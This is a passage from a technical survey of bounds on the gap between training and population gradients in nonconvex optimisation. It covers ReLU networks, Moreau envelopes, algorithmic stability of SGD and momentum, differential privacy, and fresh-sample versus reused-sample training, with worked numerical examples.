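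The argument still works if we count regions instead of centres. For each training example, a hyperplane through the origin separates the weights that activate the ReLU from those that don't. The n hyperplanes cut the space into at most about (en/d)^d regions, and the training gradient is constant within each region. After symmetrisation, a union bound over the regions bounds the gap at order √(d·log(n/d)/n). *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018) proves a uniform bound on the gap for networks with one hidden layer, so its guarantee allows gradient descent to reuse the same examples at every step, whereas an earlier analysis needed fresh ones each time.

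The population risk is often smoother than the training risk, because a small change in w turns a ReLU unit on or off for only a small share of inputs when their distribution is continuous. *Convergence analysis for gradient flows in the training of artificial neural networks* (2021) proves this for inputs with a probability density, for any unit whose weights and bias are not all zero. *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021) shows that the risk of a network with one hidden layer is continuously differentiable wherever no unit has all-zero weights and bias. This helps because the descent inequality for the population risk needs only F to be smooth. The two-step route is harder to adapt, since it starts from a convergence theorem for F_S, which usually assumes that F_S is smooth.

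### The dimension returns

For smooth generalised linear models with inputs and weights of norm at most 1, the Rademacher complexity of the gradients is of order √n, whatever the number of parameters. Theorem 5 of Foster and colleagues (2018) shows that this fails for a single ReLU, because for some training inputs the complexity is at least a constant times the smaller of √(dn) and n.

The construction uses d different inputs, each repeated n/d times. The i-th input has a zero in coordinate i and 1/√d in every other coordinate. All labels are −1, so an example is on when ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 0.

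1. Toss a coin for every example and add up the signs of the copies of each input. Each total is typically of size √(n/d), and about half the totals are positive.
2. The d inputs are linearly independent, so for any subset of them, some w switches on exactly that subset. Choose the inputs with positive totals.
3. The inputs are nearly parallel, so their contributions add up almost in a straight line, to a length of about 0.4√(dn).

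If d is at least n, every example can have its own input. Some w then switches on exactly the examples with sign +1, and the length is about n/2.

The same inputs also produce an actual gradient gap. Suppose we draw a million examples uniformly from 1,000 such inputs. Some inputs will appear more often than expected, and the w that switches on only those inputs has a gap of about 0.4√(d/n) = 0.013. The typical gap at a w fixed in advance is at most 0.001.

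The example requires nearly parallel inputs. If the inputs were spread evenly over the unit sphere, their standard deviation in any one direction would be 1/√d. This factor would cancel the √d from counting regions and leave a gap of order √(log n/n).

### The soft-margin condition

Counting regions is pessimistic if most examples lie far from the boundary where they switch. The margin of an input x is |⟨w, x⟩|/(‖w‖‖x‖), the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x. Fix an increasing function φ in advance. A setting w satisfies the soft-margin condition of Foster and colleagues if, for every γ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction φ(γ) of the training inputs have a margin of γ or less. Theorem 6 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to logarithms, the gap at every such w is at most the smallest value over γ of

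√φ(4γ) + √(log(1/δ)/n)/γ + 1/(√γ·n^(1/4)).

The proof counts on/off patterns separately for two groups of examples. Roughly φ(γ)·n examples lie near the boundary and can have any pattern. The others have a margin of at least γ, and a classical result limits them to about n^(1/γ²) patterns in any dimension, so 1/γ² in effect replaces d. The last term in the bound appears because margins on the training set match margins in the population only up to an error of order 1/(γ√n).

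For φ(γ) = √γ, the best choice is γ = n^(−1/3), which gives a bound of order n^(−1/12). With a million examples this is about 0.3, in a problem where no gradient is longer than 1. Halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many examples. The bound is smaller than √(d/n) only when d exceeds n^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million examples.

The condition can also make the bound depend on the dimension again. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, almost all cosines are of order 1/√d, so φ(γ) has to be about 0.8√d·γ. With d = 1,000 and a million examples, the bound exceeds 1, although the true gap for such inputs has no factor √d.

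### Smoothing the loss with the Moreau envelope

When a loss has a kink, even the gradient is a poor measure of progress. The slope of |w| is 1 or −1 right up to the minimum, so it doesn't shrink as training approaches the solution. At the kink, theorists replace the gradient with a set of subgradients, the slopes of the lines that touch the function there without crossing it. For |w| at zero, this set is the interval from −1 to 1.

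Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, compare smoothed versions of the two risks instead. The Moreau envelope of F is

F_λ(w) = min_v { F(v) + ‖v − w‖²/(2λ) }.

The envelope of |w| equals w²/(2λ) when |w| ≤ λ and |w| − λ/2 otherwise, so its slope shrinks to zero as w approaches the minimum.

The theory requires the loss to be ρ-weakly convex, which means that adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex. An example is the loss |⟨a, w⟩² − b| for phase retrieval, which recovers a signal w from squared measurements. With λ = 1/(2ρ), the minimising v is unique and the envelope's gradient is 2ρ(w − v). If this gradient has norm ε, v is within ε/(2ρ) of w and F has a subgradient of norm ε at v. A small envelope gradient therefore means that w is close to an approximately stationary point.

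Suppose that no per-example slope exceeds G. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w in a ball of radius r satisfies, up to a constant,

‖∇F_λ(w) − ∇F_{S,λ}(w)‖ ≤ G·√(d·log(rρn/δ)/n).

The proof uses the minimiser v for the training risk. Replacing one example moves v by at most 2G/(ρn), because the function that v minimises is strongly convex with parameter at least ρ. The expected gap between the envelope gradients at a fixed w is therefore at most 4G/√n. When w moves, v moves at most twice as far, so the covering argument applies again and introduces the factor √d.

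A second theorem gives a bound that does not depend on the number of parameters. If the training and population losses differ by at most ν everywhere, their envelope gradients differ by at most √(8ρν). This is the bound from the first section with ρ in place of L, so it does not require smoothness. For losses that depend on w only through a few inner products with the data, ν is of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension, and the envelope gap is of order n^(−1/4). That is about 0.03 for a million examples, compared with 0.3 in the soft-margin example, and it requires no margin condition. The theorem applies to the convex perceptron loss above. The covering bound is smaller only when d is below √n. Davis and Drusvyatskiy leave open whether the rate can improve to n^(−1/2).

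### Comparing whole sets of subgradients

The envelope bound gives no direct information about the subgradients of F at w itself. *Subgradient Selection Convergence Implies Uniform Subdifferential Set Convergence* (Ruan, 2024) compares the full sets of subgradients of F_S and F at the same w, using the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

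Theorem 1 applies to weakly convex losses and to any rule that chooses one subgradient of each risk at every w. If the two chosen subgradients differ by at most t throughout an open region, the full sets of subgradients are also within t of each other throughout that region. A bound at a single point is not enough. For |w| and 2|w| at zero, a rule could choose 0 for both, although the sets [−1, 1] and [−2, 2] are at distance 1. In an open region around zero, the bound must also hold at nearby points, where the slopes differ by 1, so t is at least 1. The general proof uses the same idea. Both risks have an ordinary gradient at almost every point, and the set at a kink consists of the limits of nearby gradients and their weighted averages, so a bound on the gradients carries over to the sets.

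We can therefore pick whichever subgradient is easiest to analyse. For losses of the form h(c(w; z)), where h is a convex function of one variable and c is smooth, Ruan selects one built from on/off indicators. Up to constants, and for n large enough, the resulting bound on the distance between the sets is

√((d + V·log n + log(1/δ))/n).

Here V is the VC dimension of the indicators, the largest number of examples that they can switch on and off in every combination. If c is a polynomial of degree K in w, V is at most of order d·log(Kd), so the rate is √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors. For the single ReLU, this rate matches the order of the gap in the example with nearly parallel inputs. Unlike many earlier results, the theorem does not assume that the population risk is differentiable.

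Comparing subdifferentials in Hausdorff distance is stricter than comparing envelopes. For example, replacing |w| with ½|w − s| + ½|w + s| splits the kink at zero into two, at −s and s. At zero, the subdifferential of |w| is [−1, 1] and that of the second function is {0}, so they are at distance 1 however small s is, although the envelopes are almost the same. For envelope gradients, the covering theorem of Davis and Drusvyatskiy already gives a rate of √(d/n). The n^(−1/4) rate that Ruan describes as the limit of the envelope approach applies only to the argument through loss values.

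### Smoothing a rough training loss

The averaging algorithm of Jin and colleagues from the first section handles a training loss that is close to the population loss in value but not in slope. Let g be a vector of independent normal variables with standard deviation s, and let F̃_S(w) = E F_S(w + g). The gradient of this average depends only on loss values:

∇F̃_S(w) = E[g·F_S(w + g)]/s².

If the empirical risk F_S and the population risk F differ by at most ν, smoothing both at scale s gives gradients that differ by at most ν/s. Smoothing also changes the gradient of F by at most κds²/2, where κ bounds how fast the Hessian of F changes. Increasing s therefore lowers the first bound but raises the second.

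In the first section's example, ½w² + 0.01·sin(10,000w), averaging with s = 0.001 multiplies the sine wave by e^(−50). This cuts the slope error from 100 to about 10^(−20) and changes ½w² only by a constant, so gradient descent on the smoothed risk goes to the minimum at zero.

In general, choosing s = √(ε/(κd)) keeps the blurring error at order ε. A gradient error of order ε then requires ν to be at most of order ε^1.5/√(κd). The theorem's condition is stricter, with d in place of √d, because it also ensures that the Hessians match, which lets the algorithm avoid saddle points. The algorithm estimates the smoothed gradient from differences F_S(w + g) − F_S(w), without differentiating F_S, and adds a small random perturbation at each step.

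Jin and colleagues apply this to a single ReLU with squared loss, normal inputs and noisy labels. The training risk has a kink along the hyperplane perpendicular to each input, while the population risk is smooth except at the origin. Away from the origin the two differ by at most order √(d/n), and κ is of order d. The algorithm then finds the true weights to within ε, with at least constant probability, from about d⁴/ε³ examples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 this is 10¹¹ examples, whereas linear regression with the same noise needs about d/ε² = 10,000. The number is so large because the method uses only the closeness of the loss values and ignores what is known about the gradients.

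### Deep ReLU networks

Region counting extends to deep networks. Once we fix which units are on in the earlier layers, the input to each unit is a polynomial in the weights. By a theorem from algebraic geometry that Ruan also uses, N polynomials of degree K in d variables have at most (50KN/d)^d sign patterns. Applying this theorem layer by layer to a network with k layers bounds the gap by a quantity of order G√(kd/n), up to logarithms, for weights in a bounded region. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images, √(kd/n) is about 60, so the bound is vacuous. The bound in the soft-margin theorem does not depend on the number of parameters, but the theorem covers only a single ReLU.

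The envelope theorems do not cover ReLU networks with squared loss, because that loss is not weakly convex. Even for one unit, if y is positive, the slope of (y − max(t, 0))² drops suddenly from 0 to −2y as t rises through zero, and adding a parabola cannot make such a kink convex. Ruan's rate theorem excludes this loss for the same reason.

Ruan's Theorem 1′ does apply to deep ReLU networks with the usual losses. It extends the result on selected subgradients to any locally Lipschitz function, meaning one whose slopes are bounded near each point, if the sets are Clarke subdifferentials, which consist of limits of nearby gradients and averages of those limits. But the theorem only converts one bound into another, so it still needs a bound on the selected subgradients, and region counting gives only a vacuous one. Stability arguments, which the next section covers, can avoid uniform convergence.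 They exist for both the Moreau envelope and Goldstein stationarity, a measure based on averages of the gradients in a small ball around w.

The smoothing theorem of Jin and colleagues places no condition on the form of F_S, so it allows a deep ReLU network whenever the population risk is smooth enough. However, it requires an impractically small loss gap ν. With 11 million parameters, ε = 0.1 and constants set to 1, ν must be below 3 × 10^(−9). The loss gap is typically of order 1/√n even at a fixed w, so this would take about 10¹⁷ examples.

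## Bounding the gap through the stability of the training algorithm

Unlike uniform convergence, a stability argument bounds the gradient gap only at the model that training returns. If replacing one training example barely changes that model, the gap should be about as large as it would be at a model chosen before seeing the data. Most of the resulting bounds do not contain the number of parameters.

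### Stability in gradients

Let A(S) be the parameters that a training algorithm A returns for the training set S. Two training sets are neighbours if they differ in one example. Lei's paper on nonsmooth problems (2022, revised 2023) defines A as ε-uniformly stable in gradients if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every example z,

E_A‖∇f(A(S); z) − ∇f(A(S′); z)‖² ≤ ε².

Here E_A averages over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order in which SGD draws examples, and both runs share the same choices. Theorem 4.4 of the paper then states that

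E‖∇F_S(A(S)) − ∇F(A(S))‖ ≤ 4ε + √(E σ²(A(S))/n),

where σ²(w) is again the variance of the per-example gradient at w. The second term is what the calculation at a fixed w would give, and 4ε is the cost of choosing w with the data.

In the running example, the gradient is w − z, so ε is the largest distance between the two trained models. To keep ε finite, we cut off the normal distribution at distance 20 from μ, which removes almost none of its probability. Two examples are then at most 40 apart, so replacing one moves the sample mean by at most 40/10,000, which gives ε ≤ 0.004. The bound is 4 · 0.004 + 0.1 = 0.116, compared with a true gap of 0.1 and a covering bound of 0.91.

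### Why the argument for losses fails for gradients

Stability theory began with the loss gap, where the proof is short. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example zᵢ′. The model A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) has never met zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ equals its expected population risk. Averaging over i gives

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n)·Σᵢ E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ)].

If replacing an example changes no loss by more than ε, the expected loss gap is at most ε.

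The same identity holds for gradients, but it bounds only the length of the average gap vector, and we need the average length of the gap vector. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same w has ε = 0. Its average gap vector is zero, but on a typical training set the gap has length about σ/√n. A bound on the average length therefore needs a sampling term as well as ε, and the proof has to show that the sampling errors of different examples mostly cancel.

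Lei splits n times the gap into three sums over i, with the terms

- aᵢ = E[∇F(A(S)) − ∇F(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾))],
- ξᵢ = E[∇F(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)) − ∇f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ)],
- bᵢ = E[∇f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − ∇f(A(S); zᵢ)],

where the expectations are over zᵢ′ only. The proof then has four steps.

1. Both aᵢ and bᵢ compare models trained on neighbouring sets, so each has expected length at most ε. Together they contribute 2ε to the gap.
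2. Each ξᵢ has mean zero over the draw of zᵢ, because A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) does not depend on zᵢ. Its expected squared length is at most the gradient variance.
3. The vectors ξᵢ and ξⱼ are not independent, since ξᵢ depends on zⱼ through the model. Replacing zⱼ with a fresh example removes that dependence and changes ξᵢ by at most 2ε in root mean square. The expected inner product of ξᵢ and ξⱼ is therefore at most 4ε².
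4. The expected squared length of Σξᵢ is then at most nσ² + 4n²ε². Taking the square root and dividing by n gives at most σ/√n + 2ε.

### SGD: did training ever draw the example?

To apply the theorem to SGD, we need a value for ε. Suppose that S and S′ differ in one example, and run SGD on both with the same random draws. If neither run ever draws that example, the two models are identical. Otherwise the gradients at the two models differ by at most 2G, where G bounds the gradient norms. The chance of drawing a given example in T steps is at most T/n, so

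ε² ≤ 4G²·T/n, or ε ≤ 2G·√(T/n).

This argument doesn't require convexity or small steps, and it applies to any method whose output depends only on the examples it draws, including Adam and AdaGrad. It doesn't apply to variance-reduction methods such as SVRG, which regularly compute the full training gradient and so use every example.

With T steps of size about 1/(G√T), SGD brings the training gradient to order T^(−1/4), but the stability term √(T/n) grows with T. The two are equal when T is of order n^(2/3), which gives a population gradient of order n^(−1/6), whatever the number of parameters d. For n = 1,000,000, SGD then takes 10,000 steps, which use at most 1% of the data, and the bound is of order 0.1. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples. With constants set to 1, Lei's 2025 bound through uniform convergence is smaller when d is below n^(2/3), which is 10,000 in this example.

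The constants matter at this scale. The stability term is 8G√(T/n) = 0.8G. If G, L and the starting risk are all 1, the best step size gives an optimisation term of 0.12 and a total of 0.92, which is barely better than the limit of 1 that already holds for the length of every gradient. Once T exceeds n/64, about 16,000 steps, the stability term alone is larger than G.

For T below n, a more direct argument gives a smaller bound. Training never draws at least n − T of the examples, and the final model is independent of those, so their deviations cancel as they would at a fixed w and contribute at most σ/√n. Each of the other examples, at most T in number, contributes at most 2G/n. The expected gap is therefore at most

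σ/√n + 2G·T/n,

which is about 0.02G after 10,000 steps. Balancing T/n against T^(−1/4) gives T of order n^(4/5) and a rate of n^(−1/5), or 0.06 for a million examples.

Both arguments assume that a single use of an example may change the model completely, so they require T to be much smaller than n. Lei calls the case T > n an open problem for nonconvex SGD, and notes that one-pass SGD, the subject of the next section, has better guarantees. The rate improves to n^(−1/4) under a strong growth condition, which requires the average squared per-example gradient to be at most a constant times the squared training gradient. Under this condition, every per-example gradient is zero wherever the training gradient is zero, and SGD can keep a constant step size. About 1,000 steps on a million examples then give a bound of order 0.03.

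### Tracking how far two runs drift apart

An older argument by Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) does use the fact that one step changes the model only a little. Once the two runs differ, each step on a shared example can multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + ηL, so over many steps the distance can grow by a factor of up to e^(L·Ση_t). With L = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that factor is about 10⁴³.

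Step sizes c/t keep the growth under control, because their sum is only about c·log T. The two runs are identical for the first t₀ steps with probability at least 1 − t₀/n, and from then on the distance grows by at most (T/t₀)^(Lc). Choosing the best t₀ gives a stability bound for losses of order

T^(Lc/(Lc+1))/n.

For Lc = 1 this is √T/n, which, with a million examples, is only 0.001 after a million steps and stays below 1 for up to 10¹² steps. But training progresses slowly, and as Lei points out, the guarantee on the training gradient improves only logarithmically in T. Step sizes of 1/t would need about 10⁴³ steps to add up to the same total as 10,000 steps of size 0.01.

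### Convex losses: momentum and preconditioning

For a convex L-smooth loss, a gradient step on a shared example never increases the distance between the two runs if η ≤ 2/L. Training can then pass through the data many times. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, bound the expected squared distance between the two models for SGD with momentum, which moves along a decaying sum of past gradients:

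m_t = βm_{t−1} + ∇f(w_t; z_i), w_{t+1} = w_t − ηm_t.

After T steps, the expected squared distance is at most

(2(1+β)²/(1−β)³ + T/((1−β)²n)) · (8eLη²/n) · Σ E F_S(w_t),

where e is Euler's number. The losses must be convex, smooth and nonnegative, but their gradients need not be bounded. The sum of training risks means that a model that fits quickly is also more stable.

The paper itself bounds the loss gap, but the proof of Theorem 4.4 averages over training sets, so L times the root-mean-square distance can replace ε in that theorem. For plain SGD (β = 0) with L = 1, an average training risk of 1, and a million steps of size 0.001 on a million examples, the distance is about 0.008 and the gradient gap is at most 0.032 + σ/1,000. The bound for nonconvex losses is vacuous after that many steps.

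Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might harm performance on new data. According to Lei and colleagues, momentum worsens stability by a factor of at most order (1−β)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for the common β = 0.9. Much of this factor comes from larger steps, because momentum multiplies the effective step size by 1/(1−β). After at least n/(1−β) steps, the bound on the squared distance is less than 10 times the bound for plain SGD at the same effective step size. With suitable step sizes, the excess risk is then of order √(F(w*)/n), or 1/n if F(w*) is below 1/n. For β = 0.9, reaching this rate takes ten passes through the data, and η must be below about 0.0025/L.

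The average over training sets matters here. For Nesterov's variant of momentum with full training gradients, Attia and Koren constructed a convex problem on which the worst-case change in the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Vary and colleagues study preconditioned SGD, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix P, as second-order methods do approximately. Their analysis along the training path requires every per-example loss to be smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is bounded below as well as above. Each step then shrinks the distance between the two runs. Reusing examples makes the noise depend on the current parameters, but the extra error is at most proportional to the distance itself, so the shrinking absorbs it if n is large compared with the condition numbers of the problem. With H and Σ as before, the excess risk after many steps is at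 most of order

tr(PΣ)/(λ_min(PH)·n),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Suppose that there are two parameters and that H and Σ both have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Plain SGD (P = I) gives 101/n, while P = H⁻¹ gives 2/n. A matching lower bound for a single pass shows that the difference is real for steps of size proportional to 1/t.

This difference disappears at full convergence, because every P leads to the same training minimum. The earlier bound under the PL condition therefore does not contain P. It requires PL for the training risk of every training set, and a condition that matches the minimisers of neighbouring training risks. The constants along the path are also large. In the running example with P = I, the bound is 64 · 100/10,000 = 0.64, which is 128 times the true excess risk.

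### Nonsmooth losses

For losses with kinks, Lei bounds the gap between the gradients of the two Moreau envelopes. Suppose that F_S and F are ρ-weakly convex, that no per-example slope exceeds G, and that replacing one example moves the trained parameters by at most ε on average. Theorem 4.6 then states that

E‖∇F_{S,λ}(A(S)) − ∇F_λ(A(S))‖ ≤ 4G/√n + √(32Gρε), with λ = 1/(2ρ).

The short argument for losses also bounds the gap between envelope gradients. By the formula in the previous section, this gap is 2ρ times the distance between the minimisers v for the training and population risks. If we treat each minimiser as the output of an algorithm, that algorithm is stable too, so its expected training and population losses are close. Both minimisers are therefore almost optimal for the same strongly convex function, so the distance between them is at most of the order of the square root of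 the difference in loss.

For SGD, the drawing argument gives ε ≤ 2RT/n, where R bounds the norm of the trained parameters. The stability term is again of order √(T/n), and the rate after n^(2/3) steps is again n^(−1/6).

Chen and colleagues drop weak convexity and use Goldstein stationarity. The Goldstein set of F at w with radius r contains all subgradients at points within r of w, and all their weighted averages. If it contains a short vector, w is approximately stationary at scale r. Averaging F over a ball of radius r gives a smooth function whose gradient at w belongs to this set, so bounding the gap between the gradients of the averaged risks is enough.

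The theorem assumes that the slope of each example's loss is at most a constant, which may differ between examples, and that the p-th power of this constant has a finite mean for some p between 1 and 2. The losses may have any kind of kink. A network with several trained layers violates the assumption unless its weights are bounded, because its slopes grow with the weights. The algorithm, online-to-nonconvex conversion, chooses each move by online gradient descent and measures the gradient at a random point along the move. Its rate is n^(−(p−1)/(3p−1)), which is n^(−1/5) for p = 2, with a constant in front of order G + Δ/r. Here G bounds the p-th moment of the slopes and Δ is the starting excess of the training risk. With G = Δ = 1, r = 0.1 and n equal to a million examples, the bound is of order 11 · 0.063 = 0.69.

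### High-probability bounds and heavy tails

These theorems bound averages over many training sets, but in practice we usually train on one. Zhu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n^2)*, assume that no per-example gradient is longer than G and that the algorithm is stable in gradients without averaging over its random choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants, the gap is then at most

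√(E‖∇f(A(S); Z)‖²·log(1/δ)/n) + G·log(1/δ)/n + ε·log n·log(1/δ),

where the expectation is over a new example Z. An earlier bound by Fan and Lei (2024) had G/√n in place of the first two terms. If G = 10, the typical gradient at the trained model is 0.1 and n = 1,000,000, the sampling part falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001, leaving out logarithms. Under a population version of the strong growth condition, the 1/√n term disappears. An algorithm with ε of order 1/n that reaches a zero training gradient then has a population gradient of order 1/n, up to logarithms.

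It is hard to find an algorithm with a small ε in this stricter sense. The drawing argument does not give a small ε for SGD, since the examples drawn in any particular run may matter a great deal. Zhu and colleagues note that the known bounds for nonconvex losses become meaningless once the number of steps exceeds n.

Heavy-tailed gradients invalidate a different part of the proof, the bound on the variance of ξᵢ. Chen and colleagues clip each gradient deviation at a length τ. The clipped part has finite variance, so Lei's argument applies to it, and the remainder has a mean length of at most order τ^(1−p). The best τ is of order n^(1/p), which gives the bound 4ε + C·n^(−(p−1)/p) described in the first section, where C is at most 3 times the noise scale.

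They apply this to clipped SGD, which shortens any gradient above a threshold, and to normalised SGD, which takes steps of fixed length. If each step has length at most η, two runs are at most 2ηT apart after T steps, so their gradients differ by at most 2LηT, however large the gradients are. This bound replaces the uniform gradient bound in Lei's analysis, but it makes ε grow faster with T. The table shows the rates for a million examples, with all constants set to 1.

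| Method and measure | Draws | Rate, finite variance (p = 2) | Value | Rate, p = 1.5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, gradient (Lei) | 10,000 | n^(−1/6) | 0.10 | not covered | |
| Clipped SGD, gradient (Chen and colleagues) | 100 | n^(−1/12) | 0.32 | n^(−1/15) | 0.40 |
| Normalised SGD, gradient (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000 | n^(−1/8) | 0.18 | n^(−1/9) | 0.22 |
| Online-to-nonconvex, Goldstein (Chen and colleagues) | 4,000 | n^(−1/5) | 0.06 | n^(−1/7) | 0.14 |

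The draws are for p = 2. Under the theory, normalised SGD stops after 32 steps of 32 examples each, which together use a thousandth of the data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a form of stability that an algorithm can enforce by adding noise. An algorithm is (θ, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^θ·P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ.

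If training is (θ, δ)-differentially private with small θ and δ, someone who sees the trained model can learn little about whether a particular example was in the training set. Privacy also limits overfitting. For a loss between 0 and 1, the model's expected loss on a training example is within e^θ − 1 + δ of its expected loss on a fresh one. When δ is negligible, this bound is about 0.01 for θ = 0.01, but for θ = 1 it is 1.7, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. Zhou and colleagues (2020) used privacy to analyse adaptive gradient methods with large batches. Lei notes that their bound depends on the dimension because of the added noise.

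Private SGD adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of each gradient. Replacing an example changes a gradient by at most 2G, so if s is several times G, the noisy gradients from the two examples have almost the same distribution. Random sampling further reduces the effect of the replacement, because each step uses a given example with probability only 1/n.

Lei analyses this method for weakly convex losses, with s² about 6G²(log(1/δ)/θ + 1) when T is much smaller than n². The noise does not depend on the data, so the drawing argument gives the same ε as before. The cost is in the optimisation error, where the noise adds a term of order ρηds² to the squared envelope gradient of the training risk. The number of parameters therefore returns to the bound. With the other constants set to 1, the population bound becomes

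n^(−1/6)·(1 + d^(1/6)·(log(1/δ)/θ)^(1/3)).

For θ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000 parameters, the noise in a single step is about 300 times as long as the largest possible gradient. With a million examples, the bound is 0.86, and it rises to 2.5 with a million parameters, although no gradient is longer than 1.

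## Fresh samples or reused samples

When training reuses examples, the current parameters depend on the examples that supply the next gradient, so a convergence proof has to account for the gap between training and population gradients. In one-pass training, each gradient comes from fresh examples, so a proof can bound the population risk directly. One pass is not necessarily better than many, because it limits training to n steps on n examples.

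### Why the gap term disappears

Run SGD once through the training set, w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇f(w_t; z_t), and write δ_t = ∇f(w_t; z_t) − ∇F(w_t) for the error in each gradient. The parameters w_t depend only on z₁, …, z_{t−1}, and z_t is independent of those examples. Therefore

E[δ_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}] = 0.

When SGD reuses examples, δ_t also contains the gap e_t, which need not average to zero.

The descent inequality for F becomes

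F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) − (η − Lη²/2)‖∇F(w_t)‖² − (η − Lη²)⟨∇F(w_t), δ_t⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖δ_t‖².

The inner product vanishes in expectation, because ∇F(w_t) depends only on earlier examples. If the per-example gradients have variance at most σ², the last term adds at most Lη²σ²/2. Write Δ = F(w₁) − inf F and take η ≤ 1/L. Summing over the n steps gives

(1/n)·Σ E‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηn) + Lησ².

The best step size is √(2Δ/(Lσ²n)), if this is at most 1/L, and it gives a bound of 2√(2ΔLσ²/n). This is essentially the result of Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. The bound on the squared population gradient falls like 1/√n and does not depend on d. With Δ = L = σ = 1 and a million examples, it is 0.0028.

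Ghadimi and Lan return the parameters from a randomly chosen step, and the expected squared gradient at that step equals the average in the bound. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, they run the algorithm several times independently and compare the candidates on further examples.

The dimension can still enter through σ². In the running example σ² = d = 100, so a start at distance 10 with n = 10,000 gives a bound of 2, about twice the true average over the pass. Step sizes of 1/t do far better because they bring the parameters exactly to z̄, the training minimum, after one pass. The expected squared gradient is then 0.01, and further passes cannot improve it.

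*Beyond Optimal Rates in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) points out that a stored dataset counts as fresh during the first pass if the order of the examples does not depend on their contents. But staying within one pass limits the length of the run. In that paper's experiment with 581,012 observations in batches of 256, training had to stop after 2,269 steps.

The gap does not vanish during a single pass, but the proof never uses it. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct convex problems where one pass with η = 1/√n leaves the training risk a constant above its minimum at any sample size, while the population risk is within order 1/√n of its minimum. An argument that first bounded the training risk and then the gap between training and population risk could not explain why the population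 risk is so low.

### One pass against the reuse bound

For general smooth nonconvex losses, Lei's 2025 theorem bounds the squared population gradient of SGD with reused examples at order d/n, after about n²/d² steps. A single pass over the data gives a bound of order 1/√n. With constants and logarithms set to 1, the reuse bound is smaller exactly when d is below √n, as the table shows for a million examples.

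| Parameters d | Reuse bound, d/n | Steps, n²/d² | One-pass bound, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The reuse theorem permits more than one pass only when d is below √n, which is also where its bound wins.

For generalised linear models with bounded inputs and weights, the gap is of order 1/√n in any dimension. Training to a small enough training gradient then gives a population gradient norm of order 1/√n, which is better than the n^(−1/4) of one pass. Without such structure, the dimension-free stability bound for SGD on the gradient norm is of order n^(−1/6), which is worse than one pass.

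Even for generalised linear models, one pass can match reuse on the excess risk. Foster and colleagues note that, in high dimension, SGD reaches an excess risk of ε with about 1/ε² fresh examples. When the covariance eigenvalues are at least 1/d, the variance-reduced method SNVRG needs about d/ε + d^1.5/√ε examples. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, this is 13 million examples, compared with 10 million under the reuse bound. The one-pass guarantee for SGD holds only on average over runs, while Foster and colleagues' guarantee for reused data holds with high probability.

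Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) prove in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that no one-pass method can improve on the 1/√n rate under these assumptions. Any such method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ noisy gradients to bring the gradient norm to ε, so with n gradients the squared norm is on the order of 1/√n at best. Their proof uses a function whose coordinates form a chain. Each noisy gradient reveals at most the next coordinate, and does so only with probability about ε²/σ², so finding each coordinate takes about σ²/ε² gradients. Reaching a point with a small gradient requires about 1/ε² coordinates, so the total is about σ²/ε⁴, which is on the order of 1/ε⁴ for fixed σ.

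For methods that move only along coordinates that earlier gradients have revealed, as SGD does when started at zero, the hard function has dimension 1/ε². This equals √n, the dimension at which the reuse bound loses its advantage. For arbitrary randomised methods, the construction needs about n^1.5 dimensions. The lower bound does not contradict the d/n bound because it counts gradient evaluations, and a method that makes many passes over the data can use far more than n of them.

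The 1/√n rate also depends on the variance staying bounded. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) lets the variance grow with the square of the distance from the starting point. The number of gradients needed then rises to order 1/ε⁶, so the squared gradient falls only like n^(−1/3). For a million examples, n^(−1/3) is 0.01, while 1/√n is 0.001.

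### What variance reduction changes

Spider, one of the methods that Lei analysed on reused data, also works with fresh examples. It evaluates each new example at both the current and the previous parameters and updates a running estimate of the gradient:

v_t = v_{t−1} + ∇f(w_t; z_t) − ∇f(w_{t−1}; z_t).

Training fixes both points before drawing z_t, so the correction is unbiased. Its noise is at most proportional to the distance between the two points, which is small when the steps are short. The method occasionally restarts the estimate from a large fresh batch.

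The noise bound needs mean-squared smoothness:

E‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(w′; z)‖² ≤ L²‖w − w′‖².

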